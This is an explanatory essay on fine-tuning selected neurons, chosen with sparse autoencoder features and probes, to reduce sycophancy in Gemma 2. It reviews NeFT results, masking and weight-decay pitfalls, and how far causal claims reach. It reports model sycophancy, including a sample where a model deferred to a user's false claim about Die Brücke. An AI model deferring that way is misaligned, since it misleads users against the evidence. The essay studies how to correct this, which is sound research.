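# Fine-tuning selected neurons with sparse autoencoder features: whether the neurons are the right ones and how the edits generalise

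## From features to neurons: what targeted fine-tuning claims

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. This ordinarily adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training, and can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In targeted fine-tuning, researchers try to avoid this by identifying the parts of the model that seem to produce an unwanted behaviour and training only those.

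O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried targeted fine-tuning for a typical reason. They wanted to make Google's Gemma 2 models less sycophantic, meaning less ready to defer to a user against the evidence, and they worried that broad fine-tuning would introduce new faults. The targeted approach assumes that a behaviour is located in particular parts of the model. How far that assumption holds depends on what the parts of a model are and what it means for one of them to "produce" a behaviour.

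### The parts of a transformer

Gemma 2, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each entry is a residual coordinate.

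A layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from the vector of one token to the vector of another. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network) then works on each token separately. In recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 it has three matrices of weights, the gate, up and down projections. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) gives its output as

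MLP(x) = W_down ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

where x is the residual vector after a rescaling, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and f is a fixed curve that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. The gate and up projections stretch x into a longer list, often about four times as long, and the down projection brings the result back to the original length.

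Each entry of that longer list is a hidden neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it by three weight vectors, two that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. The activation of neuron j is

a_j = f(w_gate,j · x) × (w_up,j · x)

and the block adds a_j times the neuron's output vector, which is column j of W_down, to the stream. (Gemma 2 rescales the sum once more before adding it, as the formulas in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) show.) Say the gate product is 2 and the up product is 3. Gemma's f turns 2 into about 1.95, so the activation is about 5.9 and the neuron adds 5.9 copies of its output vector. With an up product of −3 it subtracts as many. With a gate product of −4 it adds practically nothing in either case. In an illustration that Gerstner and Schütze use, the gate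 vector matches "a verb comes next" and the other two match the word "review". Such a neuron strengthens "review" as a guess for the next word, but only where a verb would fit. To ablate a neuron is to set a_j to zero, or to its average, and see what the model does without it.

Some papers use "neuron" to mean a residual coordinate, including the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, where each neuron is one entry of the vector that goes into the MLP block. A hidden neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights, and the curve f is applied to it separately, so there is at least some reason to treat it as a unit of the computation. The case for a residual coordinate is weaker because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as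 before, although each coordinate would now hold a different mixture of the original coordinates.

### Why one neuron serves several purposes

Many hidden neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes how easily a narrow test can hide this. A neuron can look like a near-perfect detector of one compound word among the phrases a researcher chose to test, yet fire for many unrelated phrases in a wider body of text.

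The usual explanation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. If a thousand neurons have to respond to ten thousand properties, the average neuron must respond to more than one. The properties can still be recovered. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where three properties share a plane and each has a direction of length one, 120 degrees from the other two. The inner product of any two directions is then −1/2. If one property is present with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and readings along the other two give −t/2. A rule that sets negative readings to zero therefore recovers all three values exactly from two dimensions. If all three properties are present with equal strength, the three vectors cancel, and no rule can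 distinguish the result from an empty input. The scheme works as long as the properties seldom occur together, and most properties of text ("is in French", "mentions a dog") are absent most of the time.

A neuron can also respond to several properties without crowding. If two properties have orthogonal directions, each aligned with one of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties. The directions still don't overlap, and rotating them back would restore the original arrangement. In both cases, a neuron that contributes to the unwanted behaviour also contributes to other things, and retraining its weights affects all of them.

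### Features and probes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding more sensible units than neurons. It is a small network, separate from the language model, which learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. For an activation vector x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + c

and its training makes the following quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

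‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z is much longer than x, and most of its entries should be zero on any one token. The columns of W_dec are the SAE's features, each a direction in the model's activation space, and z_i is how strongly feature i is active. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction of x. The second adds up the entries of z, which penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a loss of this type. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the sparsity penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active, and that some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

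This loss does not depend on what the features mean. People label a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. Sparsity tends to produce features that people can label, but it can also distort them. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for "words starting with S" that shrinks in training to "short words starting with S". The reconstruction stays accurate with fewer active features, but the original label is now wrong for long words. Different sets of features can also reach nearly the same loss, so a low loss does not prove that an SAE has found the units the model uses.

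A linear probe is simpler, and unlike an SAE it needs labels. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have marked, say, as sycophantic or not, and fit one weight to each entry of the vector so that the weighted sum predicts the mark:

probability of "sycophantic" = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The input can be the raw activations or the features z of an SAE. Large weights then point to the entries that carry most of the prediction, with the usual warning from statistics that when two entries rise and fall together, the fit can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

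Shi and colleagues warn against taking a low probe score to mean that a model lacks the information. In their example, a model stores two yes-or-no properties as a single number, the first minus the second. Taking a positive number to mean the first property is present, and a negative number to mean the second is, gives an error only when both are present. If each property is present independently with probability p, this rule explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each, or about 99 per cent for p = 0.01. The best linear probe explains only half, however rare the properties are.

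### The method in four steps

Researchers first run an SAE on examples with and without the behaviour, then train a linear probe to find the features that best distinguish the two sets. They convert these feature scores into neuron scores by multiplying the SAE's decoder matrix, W_dec, by u, the vector of probe weights. The product W_dec u has one entry for each coordinate of the activation space, and they select the coordinates with the largest entries, perhaps a few percent of the total. They then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, using a gradient mask that zeroes the gradient for every weight outside the selection. Finally, they test whether the unwanted behaviour has become rarer and whether the model can still do everything else.

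Translating features into neurons is delicate because a feature's direction usually has non-zero entries in most coordinates. Keeping only the largest few discards part of the direction, and the coordinates that are kept also carry parts of many other features. The method depends on the behaviour being concentrated in few enough coordinates for this not to matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls this assumption causal locality and lists it among those that probe-based studies commonly take for granted.

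### Four claims that sound alike

"These neurons are responsible for the behaviour" can mean at least four things, which are easy to confuse. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method had established (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*).

An example from outside computing helps distinguish the four. A restaurant with a dozen cooks serves soup that is too salty on some evenings, and the owner suspects one cook, Anna.

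The weakest version of the owner's suspicion is that Anna's presence predicts salty soup. The owner can check this with only the rota and the complaints, using evenings that played no part in forming the suspicion. The equivalent measure for a model is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers a probe gives on examples it was not trained on. The prediction could hold even if Anna doesn't make the soup salty, because she may work on Fridays, when the kitchen uses a saltier stock. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal, a model's habit of declining certain requests. A layer may predict refusal only because something in an earlier layer drives both. O'Brien and colleagues keep detection separate from intervention for a related reason, so that nobody mistakes better detection for a better intervention.

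A stronger claim is that changing the component changes the behaviour. The owner sends Anna home on evenings chosen by coin toss, which breaks the link with Fridays, and the soup improves. The equivalent in a model is ablation, or the related method of activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Even a clear effect may have a less interesting explanation. The kitchen may run late when any cook is missing, leaving the soup less time to boil down. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that a component can matter for fluent text in general, so that disturbing it affects everything the model writes, and asks for controls aimed at the particular variable under study. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a further problem with patching, which is that the new value can open a route to the output that the model does not normally use. If the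 owner hands the salt to a trainee who normally never goes near the soup, and the soup gets saltier, that does not show who salts it on other nights.

Suppose instead the owner says that Anna alone makes the soup salty. Then the soup must improve when she goes home and stay salty when another cook does. The owner should test this by sending home a cook chosen at random, and then one who shares most of Anna's shifts. For a model, researchers separately ablate the neurons their method selected, random sets of the same size, and sets of neurons whose activity correlates with that of the selected ones. If ablating a correlated set has as large an effect, the method has found only one of several sets that produce it.

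This claim has two parts, necessity and sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Researchers usually test necessity by ablation and sufficiency by patching, but both tests can mislead. Ablating a component that the model really uses may change nothing if a spare pathway takes over, and a patch that produces the behaviour shows one way to produce it when there may be others. Joshi and colleagues also argue that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which average effects over many prompts cannot settle. That seems a little strict for networks, since a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with a component switched off. But the objection keeps some force, because the researcher still has to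 decide what to hold fixed while the later layers react, and nobody can try every set, so a claim of "alone" holds only against the sets that somebody compared.

Targeted fine-tuning also assumes that the located neurons are the best ones to retrain. This is a separate question from whether they cause the behaviour, and neither implies the other. Suppose the soup is too salty, and it improves after the owner sends Anna, the suspected cook, on a course. It might have improved as much if another cook had gone. A cook who tastes every pot before it leaves the kitchen could learn to thin the salty ones, even if she had never salted any. Anna may be the one who oversalts the soup but be slow to learn, or she may come back and undersalt the fish.

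This doubt applies especially to models, because fine-tuning adjusts whatever weights it is allowed to change to lower the loss, regardless of what they did before, and even a few per cent of a large model is many weights. Targeted fine-tuning therefore needs a random-mask control, which trains an equally large set of randomly chosen components on the same data for the same number of steps, preferably repeated with several random sets. The random sets should also have the same spread over the layers as the located set. Otherwise, the benefit of choosing good layers can be mistaken for the benefit of choosing good neurons. Full fine-tuning cannot replace this control, because it differs from targeted training in the number of weights as well as their location. If random sets do as well as the located set, training a small part of the model may still be useful, but searching for the right part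 has added nothing.

Most scales for grading interpretability evidence stop before this point. Joshi and colleagues use three levels and Shi and colleagues use six, and both scales concern how well one understands the model as it stands. Lamsiyah and colleagues come closer. They consider evidence for claims about controlling a behaviour stronger when it includes a comparison with matched baselines and tests of robustness, side effects and whether the change lasts.

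### Other inputs, other behaviours

A test is out of distribution when its inputs differ in format, topic or source from the data researchers used to locate or train the behaviour. Held-out examples from the same collection do not qualify. If the training prompts are trivia questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, new trivia questions with wrong hints are held-out data, while a long argument about politics or a user seeking praise for a poem is out of distribution.

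The method can fail on such inputs in two ways. The selected neurons may be the wrong ones, because the model flatters poems through a different mechanism than the one it uses to agree with false hints. Or the neurons may be right, but the correction may depend on some detail of the training prompts, such as the phrasing of the hint. To tell these apart, researchers have to repeat both the ablation and the behavioural test on the new inputs. The probe needs a separate check. Narayanaswamy and colleagues use a protocol that tests probes built on SAE features on eight datasets unlike the training data, and compares them with probes built on raw activations as a baseline for what a linear probe could achieve.

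A side effect is any change in the model's behaviour other than the one the update was meant to produce. Some are losses of ability, such as worse arithmetic. Others affect behaviour similar to the target and are easier to miss. For example, a model that has learned to contradict users who are wrong may begin to contradict users who are right. If the test set contained only mistaken users, the update would look like a complete success. Benchmarks of general knowledge will not detect this either, nor will they detect a change of tone or a new readiness to refuse.

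Targeted fine-tuning trains fewer weights in the hope of causing fewer side effects. This is plausible, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Every later layer reads the residual stream that a retrained neuron writes to, the neuron was already involved in other computations, and even a few weights can each change a lot. The share of weights left frozen is therefore a poor measure of what else has changed. The only way to find out is to test the model on other tasks before and after training, and this only detects changes on the tasks tested.

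## How a gradient mask limits fine-tuning

The gradient mask that O'Brien and colleagues applied to Gemma 2 comes from Neuron-Level Fine-Tuning (NeFT), which Xu, Zhan and colleagues introduced in *Let's Focus on Neuron* (2024). Ordinary fine-tuning changes almost all of a model's weights. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that several kinds of further training each changed about 98 per cent of the weights in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. NeFT changed 6 per cent in its first experiment.

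### One masked step

Training repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. The model reads a batch of examples and gives a probability to each possible next token (the forward pass). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the desired tokens, averaged over the batch, so it falls as the desired answer becomes more likely. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes the gradient G, which has one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. In the simplest kind of training, each weight then moves a little against its gradient. With a mask M of zeros and ones the update is

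W ← W − η (G ⊙ M)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Wherever M is zero, W stays as it was.

Suppose a matrix has two neurons with two weights each, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The selected neuron has weights (0.50, −0.20) and gradients (0.3, −0.1), so it moves to (0.47, −0.19). The other has weights (0.10, 0.40) and larger gradients, (−0.8, 0.2), but the mask sets these to zero, so its weights don't change. For a small step, the expected fall in the loss is η times the sum of the squared gradients that remain, which is 0.078 without the mask and 0.010 with it. The mask therefore removes most of the improvement available in this step, and later updates to the selected neuron have to make up for it.

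Training still uses the frozen weights in the forward pass and to pass gradients back to earlier layers. The mask sets gradients to zero only after they have been computed, so by itself it doesn't save much computation, although *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses the same kind of mask, credits it with a large saving. Saving more requires a different design, such as keeping the trainable weights in a small separate store.

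Xu and colleagues masked only the up and down projections of each MLP block because their distributed training software couldn't handle the gate. Later methods also mask the gate. *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation* (2026) masks all three matrices. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) masks all three in the first of its two training stages. In the second stage, it masks only two but also trains three whole layers without a mask, so "neuron-level" training can also change weights outside the selected neurons.

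In NeFT, a neuron is one vector of weights in one matrix. The sizes Xu and colleagues report are consistent with vectors of 4,096 weights, the width of their model's residual stream. 100,000 such vectors contain 409.6 million weights, about 6 per cent of the model. A hidden neuron has one vector of this length in the up projection and another in the down projection, and NeFT can apparently select one without the other.

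### Selecting neurons with a probe

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They ran sentences from XNLI, a multilingual collection of such pairs, through Llama-2-7b-chat. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a sentence and trained a linear probe to predict the label. They selected the 100,000 neurons whose weights were most similar to the directions the probe learned.

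The measure was cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A neuron with a high score reads from, or writes to, a direction that predicts the label. Selecting neurons by this score doesn't test whether the model uses that direction to reach its answer, so it supports only the weakest claim about the located neurons, that they predict the behaviour.

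After training on the task, the two versions of the model had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.8 | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| NeFT, about 6% of weights | 84.9 | 76.9 | 80.2 |

Xu and colleagues don't state the language of the training examples, which affects how to interpret the French and German scores. XNLI was designed to test how well a model trained on English answers in other languages, but translated training sets also exist. The scores look more like English-only training, since full fine-tuning loses 12 points in French and almost 16 in German. If so, the gain in English was only 2.1 points, and the larger gains of 6.2 and 13.2 points reflect how well the training transferred to other languages.

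That would be a good result for generalisation, but full fine-tuning on English may simply have damaged the model's French and German, in which case any method that disturbs the model less would look better. The experiment has no random-mask control to rule this out. It also has no repeated runs, and it is odd that NeFT did better in German than in French when full fine-tuning did better in French.

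### Selecting neurons by how much training turns them

Xu and colleagues thought probes unsuitable for complex tasks such as translation, where there is no short list of labels to predict. They replaced the probe with a trial run. They fine-tuned a copy of the model with no mask, compared each neuron's weights before and after, and selected the neurons with the lowest cosine similarity:

S = (w_before · w_after) / (‖w_before‖ × ‖w_after‖)

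They then discarded the trained copy, went back to the original model and trained only the selected neurons.

This rule detects changes in the direction of a neuron's weight vector, but not in its length. If the weights go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), S is 24/25, or 0.96. If they go from (3, 4) to (6, 8), S is 1 and the rule counts the neuron as unchanged, although in the down projection this would double the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. The rule probably also favours neurons with small weights, since a change of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

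*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the trial run takes a lot of compute, because the whole model has to be fine-tuned before the targeted training can start. But the trial run can be stopped early. When Xu and colleagues selected neurons after only 800 steps, the final English-to-Chinese translations were almost as good as with neurons from the full run. They scored 28.51 against 28.70 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

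The trial runs also select fairly similar neurons from different data. When Xu and colleagues used two separate sets of 20,000 sentence pairs, the selections overlapped by 63 per cent at the smallest size, 3 per cent of the model's weights, and by 76 per cent at 12 per cent of the weights. Two random selections would overlap by about 7 and 28 per cent respectively if every up and down vector was eligible. Training on one set with neurons selected from the other gave a score of 28.57, practically the same as the 28.46 with the set's own neurons. Xu and colleagues conclude that an approximate selection is good enough.

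Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, give a reason to prefer a trial run to a probe of the untrained model. If a task is new to a model, the model doesn't yet have the mechanism that will perform it, so a search before training may pick irrelevant neurons and freeze the ones that learning would need. They propose to predict each neuron's importance after training. They fine-tune briefly on 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate, and extrapolate from the small change in the weights, Δθ:

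E_after ≈ E_now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here E is an estimate of how much the output would change if one replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting input. S is the rate at which E changes with the weights, not the cosine similarity above. K is how many times further than the trial run to extrapolate, and Chen and colleagues average over ten values of it because nobody knows where the full training would end. They report that this method guided the training of Mistral-7B better than earlier ways of locating neurons.

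The objection is weaker when fine-tuning is meant to remove an existing behaviour. A model that flatters users has some mechanism for flattery, which a researcher can look for before fine-tuning. But the neurons that cause the flattery may not be the best ones to retrain.

*Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* instead selects neurons that are active across the whole training set and whose activation varies little relative to its average. Training on that data can certainly change these neurons, but they may not be specific to it, since a neuron that is active on almost any text would also qualify.

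### The translation results

In the main experiments Xu and colleagues compared NeFT with full fine-tuning, with training only the input and output projections of the MLP blocks, and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen and adds a trainable matrix of low rank to each. The rank limits how complicated the change can be. They set it to 256, which made the number of trained weights about equal to NeFT's. The table shows BLEU scores for some of the language pairs:

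| Languages | Sentence pairs | All weights | MLP projections (41%) | LoRA (9%) | NeFT (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 20,000 | 22.22 | 24.35 | 27.15 | 28.70 |
| English to Chinese | 100,000 | 26.42 | 27.35 | 26.22 | 30.48 |
| English to French | 20,000 | 26.65 | 28.70 | 33.14 | 34.86 |
| Hindi to Chinese | 4,500 | 6.21 | 9.03 | 8.64 | 10.69 |
| English to Maori | 10,000 | 14.50 | 15.11 | 4.55 | 13.90 |

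NeFT has the best score everywhere except in Maori. It beats full fine-tuning by large margins, but full fine-tuning did poorly here. With 20,000 English-Chinese pairs, it did worse than training only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens (23.51). When the training data grew fivefold, its gap to NeFT shrank from 6.5 points to 4.1, as one would expect if it had been overfitting the smaller set. Xu and colleagues report batch sizes but no learning rates, so it's hard to know how well they tuned each method. NeFT's advantage over LoRA depends on how many weights it trains. When it trained only 0.4 per cent of them, it scored 27.21 on English to Chinese, compared with 27.13 for LoRA at rank 16.

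To test whether the selection mattered, they started with the 3 per cent of neurons with the lowest similarity and added more in two ways. One version added the neurons with the next lowest similarity. The other, "Reversed", added neurons with high similarity, whose direction had hardly changed in the trial run. The first version always did better, and the Reversed version got worse as more neurons were added. Adding neurons made little difference to the first version, with scores of 28.34, 28.67, 28.70 and 28.40 at 3, 6, 9 and 12 per cent.

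The ablation is good evidence that a bad selection can hurt, but much weaker evidence that the NeFT selection beats an average one, because Reversed selects the neurons that training had used least. A random set would score somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from this comparison. A cross-lingual summarisation test is closer to a fair control. From English to Chinese, a mask combining summarisation and translation neurons scored 26.05 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many of a reference summary's words appear in the model's summary. An equally large mask of summarisation neurons scored 23.38. The choice of neurons therefore made some difference at equal size, although the better mask here included neurons located for another task.

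In the paper's appendix, Xu and colleagues report tests of several of the trained models on other language pairs, which show side effects that the main text doesn't discuss. After training on Hindi to Chinese, the NeFT model with 9 per cent of its weights trained scored 10.69 on that pair but only 1.22 on English to Chinese. The comparable LoRA model scored 8.64 on Hindi to Chinese and 10.82 on English to Chinese. With 12 per cent trained, NeFT's English-to-Chinese score was 0.05, which means the output had almost nothing in common with the reference translations. Training on Hindi to French did similar harm to English-to-French translation. After training on French to Chinese, however, NeFT scored 6.96 on Hindi to Chinese, while LoRA scored only 0.57.

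There are no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of each ability it lost. Still, after being fine-tuned to translate Hindi into Chinese, the model could hardly translate English into Chinese, even though 88 per cent of its weights were frozen.

### Few trained weights, many changed outputs

Xu and colleagues also saw indirect changes inside the model. They ranked neurons by how strongly the model used them and compared the rankings of differently trained models. Many of the neurons that moved by more than 100,000 places had not been in the trained set. These neurons kept their original weights but received different inputs.

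Retraining one neuron can affect unrelated prompts. A token's logit is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose training changes a neuron's output vector so that each unit of the neuron's activation lowers the logit of an unwanted token by 1.5. If the activation is 2.0 on the target prompts and 1.0 on some harmless prompts, the logit falls by 3.0 on the target prompts and by 1.5 on the harmless ones. If the token had a probability of 50 per cent before the edit, and all other logits stay fixed, its probability drops to about 5 per cent on the target prompts and about 18 per cent on the harmless ones, where it may have been the right answer.

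If only the neuron's output vector changes, harmless prompts get half the effect that target prompts get, because the neuron is half as active on them. Making the edit smaller doesn't improve this ratio. Training the neuron's incoming weights can improve it by making the neuron less active on harmless prompts, but only if the two kinds of prompt differ in some way that shows up in the neuron's input. The loss also has to penalise unwanted effects on harmless prompts, which it doesn't do if all the training examples are target prompts.

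Using fewer neurons to produce the same effect requires a larger change to each one. Suppose N neurons all have activation a, and each output vector changes by an amount δ in the direction of the logit. The total effect is N × a × δ. To lower the logit by 3.0 with a = 2.0, a thousand neurons need δ = −0.0015 each, while thirty need −0.05, about 33 times as much. The total change to the weights, measured as the length of the combined vector of changes, is almost six times as large for thirty neurons as for a thousand.

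Whether this makes the side effects worse depends on which prompts activate the neurons. If a harmless prompt activates every trained neuron at half strength, the logit falls by 1.5 with either set. If each neuron instead has a 1 per cent chance of being active on a given harmless prompt, independently of the others, the average fall is 0.03 for both sets. With a thousand neurons, the logit falls by close to that average on nearly every prompt. With thirty, it doesn't change on about three quarters of the prompts and falls by 0.1 on most of the rest. A small located set can therefore pass a test with few prompts and still have a noticeable effect on the prompts that activate its neurons.

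Learning rates show the same effect. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), a separate project from NeFT, trained only weights chosen at random. With a tuned learning rate, this came close to full fine-tuning in many of its tests. The best rate rose steeply as the mask became sparser. On four of five image datasets it was 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, and on all five it was 0.1 when only 0.01 per cent of the weights could change. The loss is flatter with so few free weights, so large steps don't make training diverge and small ones don't move the weights far enough. Training with sparser masks also moved the weights further from their starting values, consistent with the calculation above.

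This complicates any comparison between masks of different sizes. With a shared learning rate, the smaller mask may perform poorly only because the model hasn't finished training, but with the rate that works best for that mask, the neurons being trained change more. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it is easy to train too little or too much when training only a few neurons, and that this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

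### Weight decay on frozen weights

A mask of zeros doesn't always keep a weight fixed. Most researchers train language models with an optimiser called AdamW, which replaces the simple update with

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w

The first subtraction uses running averages of the gradient (m) and of its square (v), and a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. If the mask has set a weight's gradient to zero from the first step, m is zero and so is this term. The second subtraction is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate set by λ and doesn't involve the gradient. Each step therefore still multiplies a masked weight by 1 − ηλ, unless the researcher excludes that weight from decay.

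With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, the factor is 0.9999999. After 1,000 steps, the weight has shrunk by about 0.01 per cent, so a weight of 0.02 would end at 0.019998. A trained weight could move by as much as 0.01 in the same run. This shrinkage is negligible here, and rounding may remove it entirely in the low-precision number formats that many people use for large models.

Weight decay can shrink the frozen weights substantially at the high learning rates that sparse masks call for. With the same decay and number of steps, a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks them by 1 per cent, while a rate of 0.1 shrinks them by 63 per cent, which would wreck most models. Xu and Zhang's design avoids this by leaving the original weights out of the optimiser and training a separate sparse matrix of changes. O'Brien and colleagues used AdamW with weight decay and don't mention excluding the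 frozen weights from it, so those weights may have shrunk slightly too.

Frozen weights can also move when the mask changes during training, as it does between the two stages of *Where Does Robustness Live?*. A newly frozen weight still has a non-zero running average m of its gradients from the earlier stage, so the optimiser would keep moving it for some steps unless its state is reset.

Common software sets weight decay for a whole matrix, so a researcher can't simply switch it off for individual neurons. It is easiest to turn decay off altogether or to reset the frozen weights to their original values after every step. The researcher can then confirm that the frozen weights are identical before and after training.

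## Sycophancy neurons in Gemma 2

O'Brien and colleagues applied masked fine-tuning to the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, using an SAE and a linear probe to choose which neurons to train. After training, both versions agreed with the user less often on two of three multiple-choice tests and more often on the third.

### The examples

The questions came from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, and from the Reddit forums ELI5 and AskHistorians. Each question had a plain prompt and a loaded one, in which the user also expressed a false belief made up by a language model. Google's Gemini answered both prompts, and a language model checked that only the answer to the loaded prompt was sycophantic.

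One pair of prompts asks which movement Die Brücke, a group of German artists, belonged to. Gemini answered Expressionism to the plain prompt. The loaded version adds that an expert panel has unanimously settled on Impressionism and that the user has to go along with it, and Gemini answered Impressionism. For fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues paired a reworded version of the loaded prompt with Gemini's answer to the plain one, so Gemma learned to answer Expressionism even when the user mentions the panel. The plain prompt didn't contain the false belief, so the answer doesn't mention it. Such examples teach a model to ignore what the user believes, which isn't quite the same as correcting the user.

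The collection has 20,000 prompts, about 1,200 of which were used to train the probe. The number used for fine-tuning is not reported, so it is hard to check the claim that the method needs much less data than usual.

The probe apparently learned from the original pairs. If so, each sycophantic example contains a user with a false belief and an answer that repeats it, while each non-sycophantic example contains neither. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting opinionated users or false statements, without detecting deference. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives some support for the second possibility. It compares the 2B model's top 100 SAE features for sycophancy with its top 100 for false statements that no user had endorsed. The two sets shared 24 features at layer 12 and 31 at layer 19, where chance would give less than one. The fine-tuning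 data include loaded prompts with honest answers, which would be a useful test, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report how the probe classified them.

The paper reports two contradictory sets of accuracies for the original task. In one, measured on 400 examples, a probe on raw activations reaches 100 per cent and a probe on SAE features reaches 93 to 100 per cent. In the other, the raw probe reaches about 60 per cent and the SAE probe about 80. The two sets may come from different tests, but they rank the probes in opposite orders, so it's unclear whether the SAE helps or hurts detection.

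Even near-perfect accuracy would be weak evidence of where to intervene. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the related model Gemma 3 that detected sycophancy with 99.6 per cent accuracy from the residual stream and 97.3 per cent from the MLP blocks. But when they used the probes for steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes), it worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

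### Joining the layers

The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection with SAEs for every layer of both models. O'Brien and colleagues recorded the maximum and mean of each feature over the tokens of an example, joined these values from several layers into one list, and trained a single probe on it. They expected a behaviour as complicated as sycophancy to be spread over many layers, and a joint probe can weigh the layers against each other. Because most features carry only noise, they first trained a probe for one pass through the data and kept only the features to which it gave large weights.

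They then tried many combinations of layers and kept the most accurate. They describe this search as covering the last 30 per cent of the layers, and warn that focusing on later layers may have missed information the model encodes earlier. But most of the layers they list as the final selection come before that range: 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 13, 15, 19 and 24 for the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and 5, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 19, 24, 29, 30 and 33 for the 9B model, which has 42. Either the description of the search or the lists must be wrong, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

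As evidence that the probe is reliable, they compare the decoded weights for layer 20 from three probes trained on different combinations of layers. The weights hardly differ. The third weight, for example, is 1.12, 1.13 and 1.11 in the three probes. This is reassuring about the fitting procedure, although layer 20 is in neither final list. It can't rule out a confound, because probes trained on the same flawed examples would also have similar weights.

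### Decoding the probe by hand

O'Brien and colleagues converted the probe's weights into scores for positions in Gemma's own vectors. They discarded the weights on the means, because the means and maxima were very similar, and multiplied the remaining weights by each layer's decoder.

Take an SAE with two features in a space of three coordinates. The first feature has the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a probe weight of 2, and the second has (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a probe weight of −1. Decoding gives

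2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.0, 1.2, −0.8)

The second coordinate ranks highest, even though the feature with the larger weight has its largest entry in the first, because the other feature cancels part of that entry. A mask that left only the top coordinate trainable would freeze the first, where the stronger feature mainly lies. In a real SAE, thousands of features add and cancel in every coordinate.

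O'Brien and colleagues write that the decoded vector works much like a probe trained on raw activations. That would be true if all the decoder vectors were perpendicular, but the two in this example have an inner product of 0.48. Suppose only the second feature is active, with strength 1, so that the activation vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The SAE probe adds −1 to its score, while the decoded vector adds only 1.0 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.04. An SAE with 16,384 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions can't make all its decoder vectors perpendicular, though most pairs are probably closer to perpendicular than these two.

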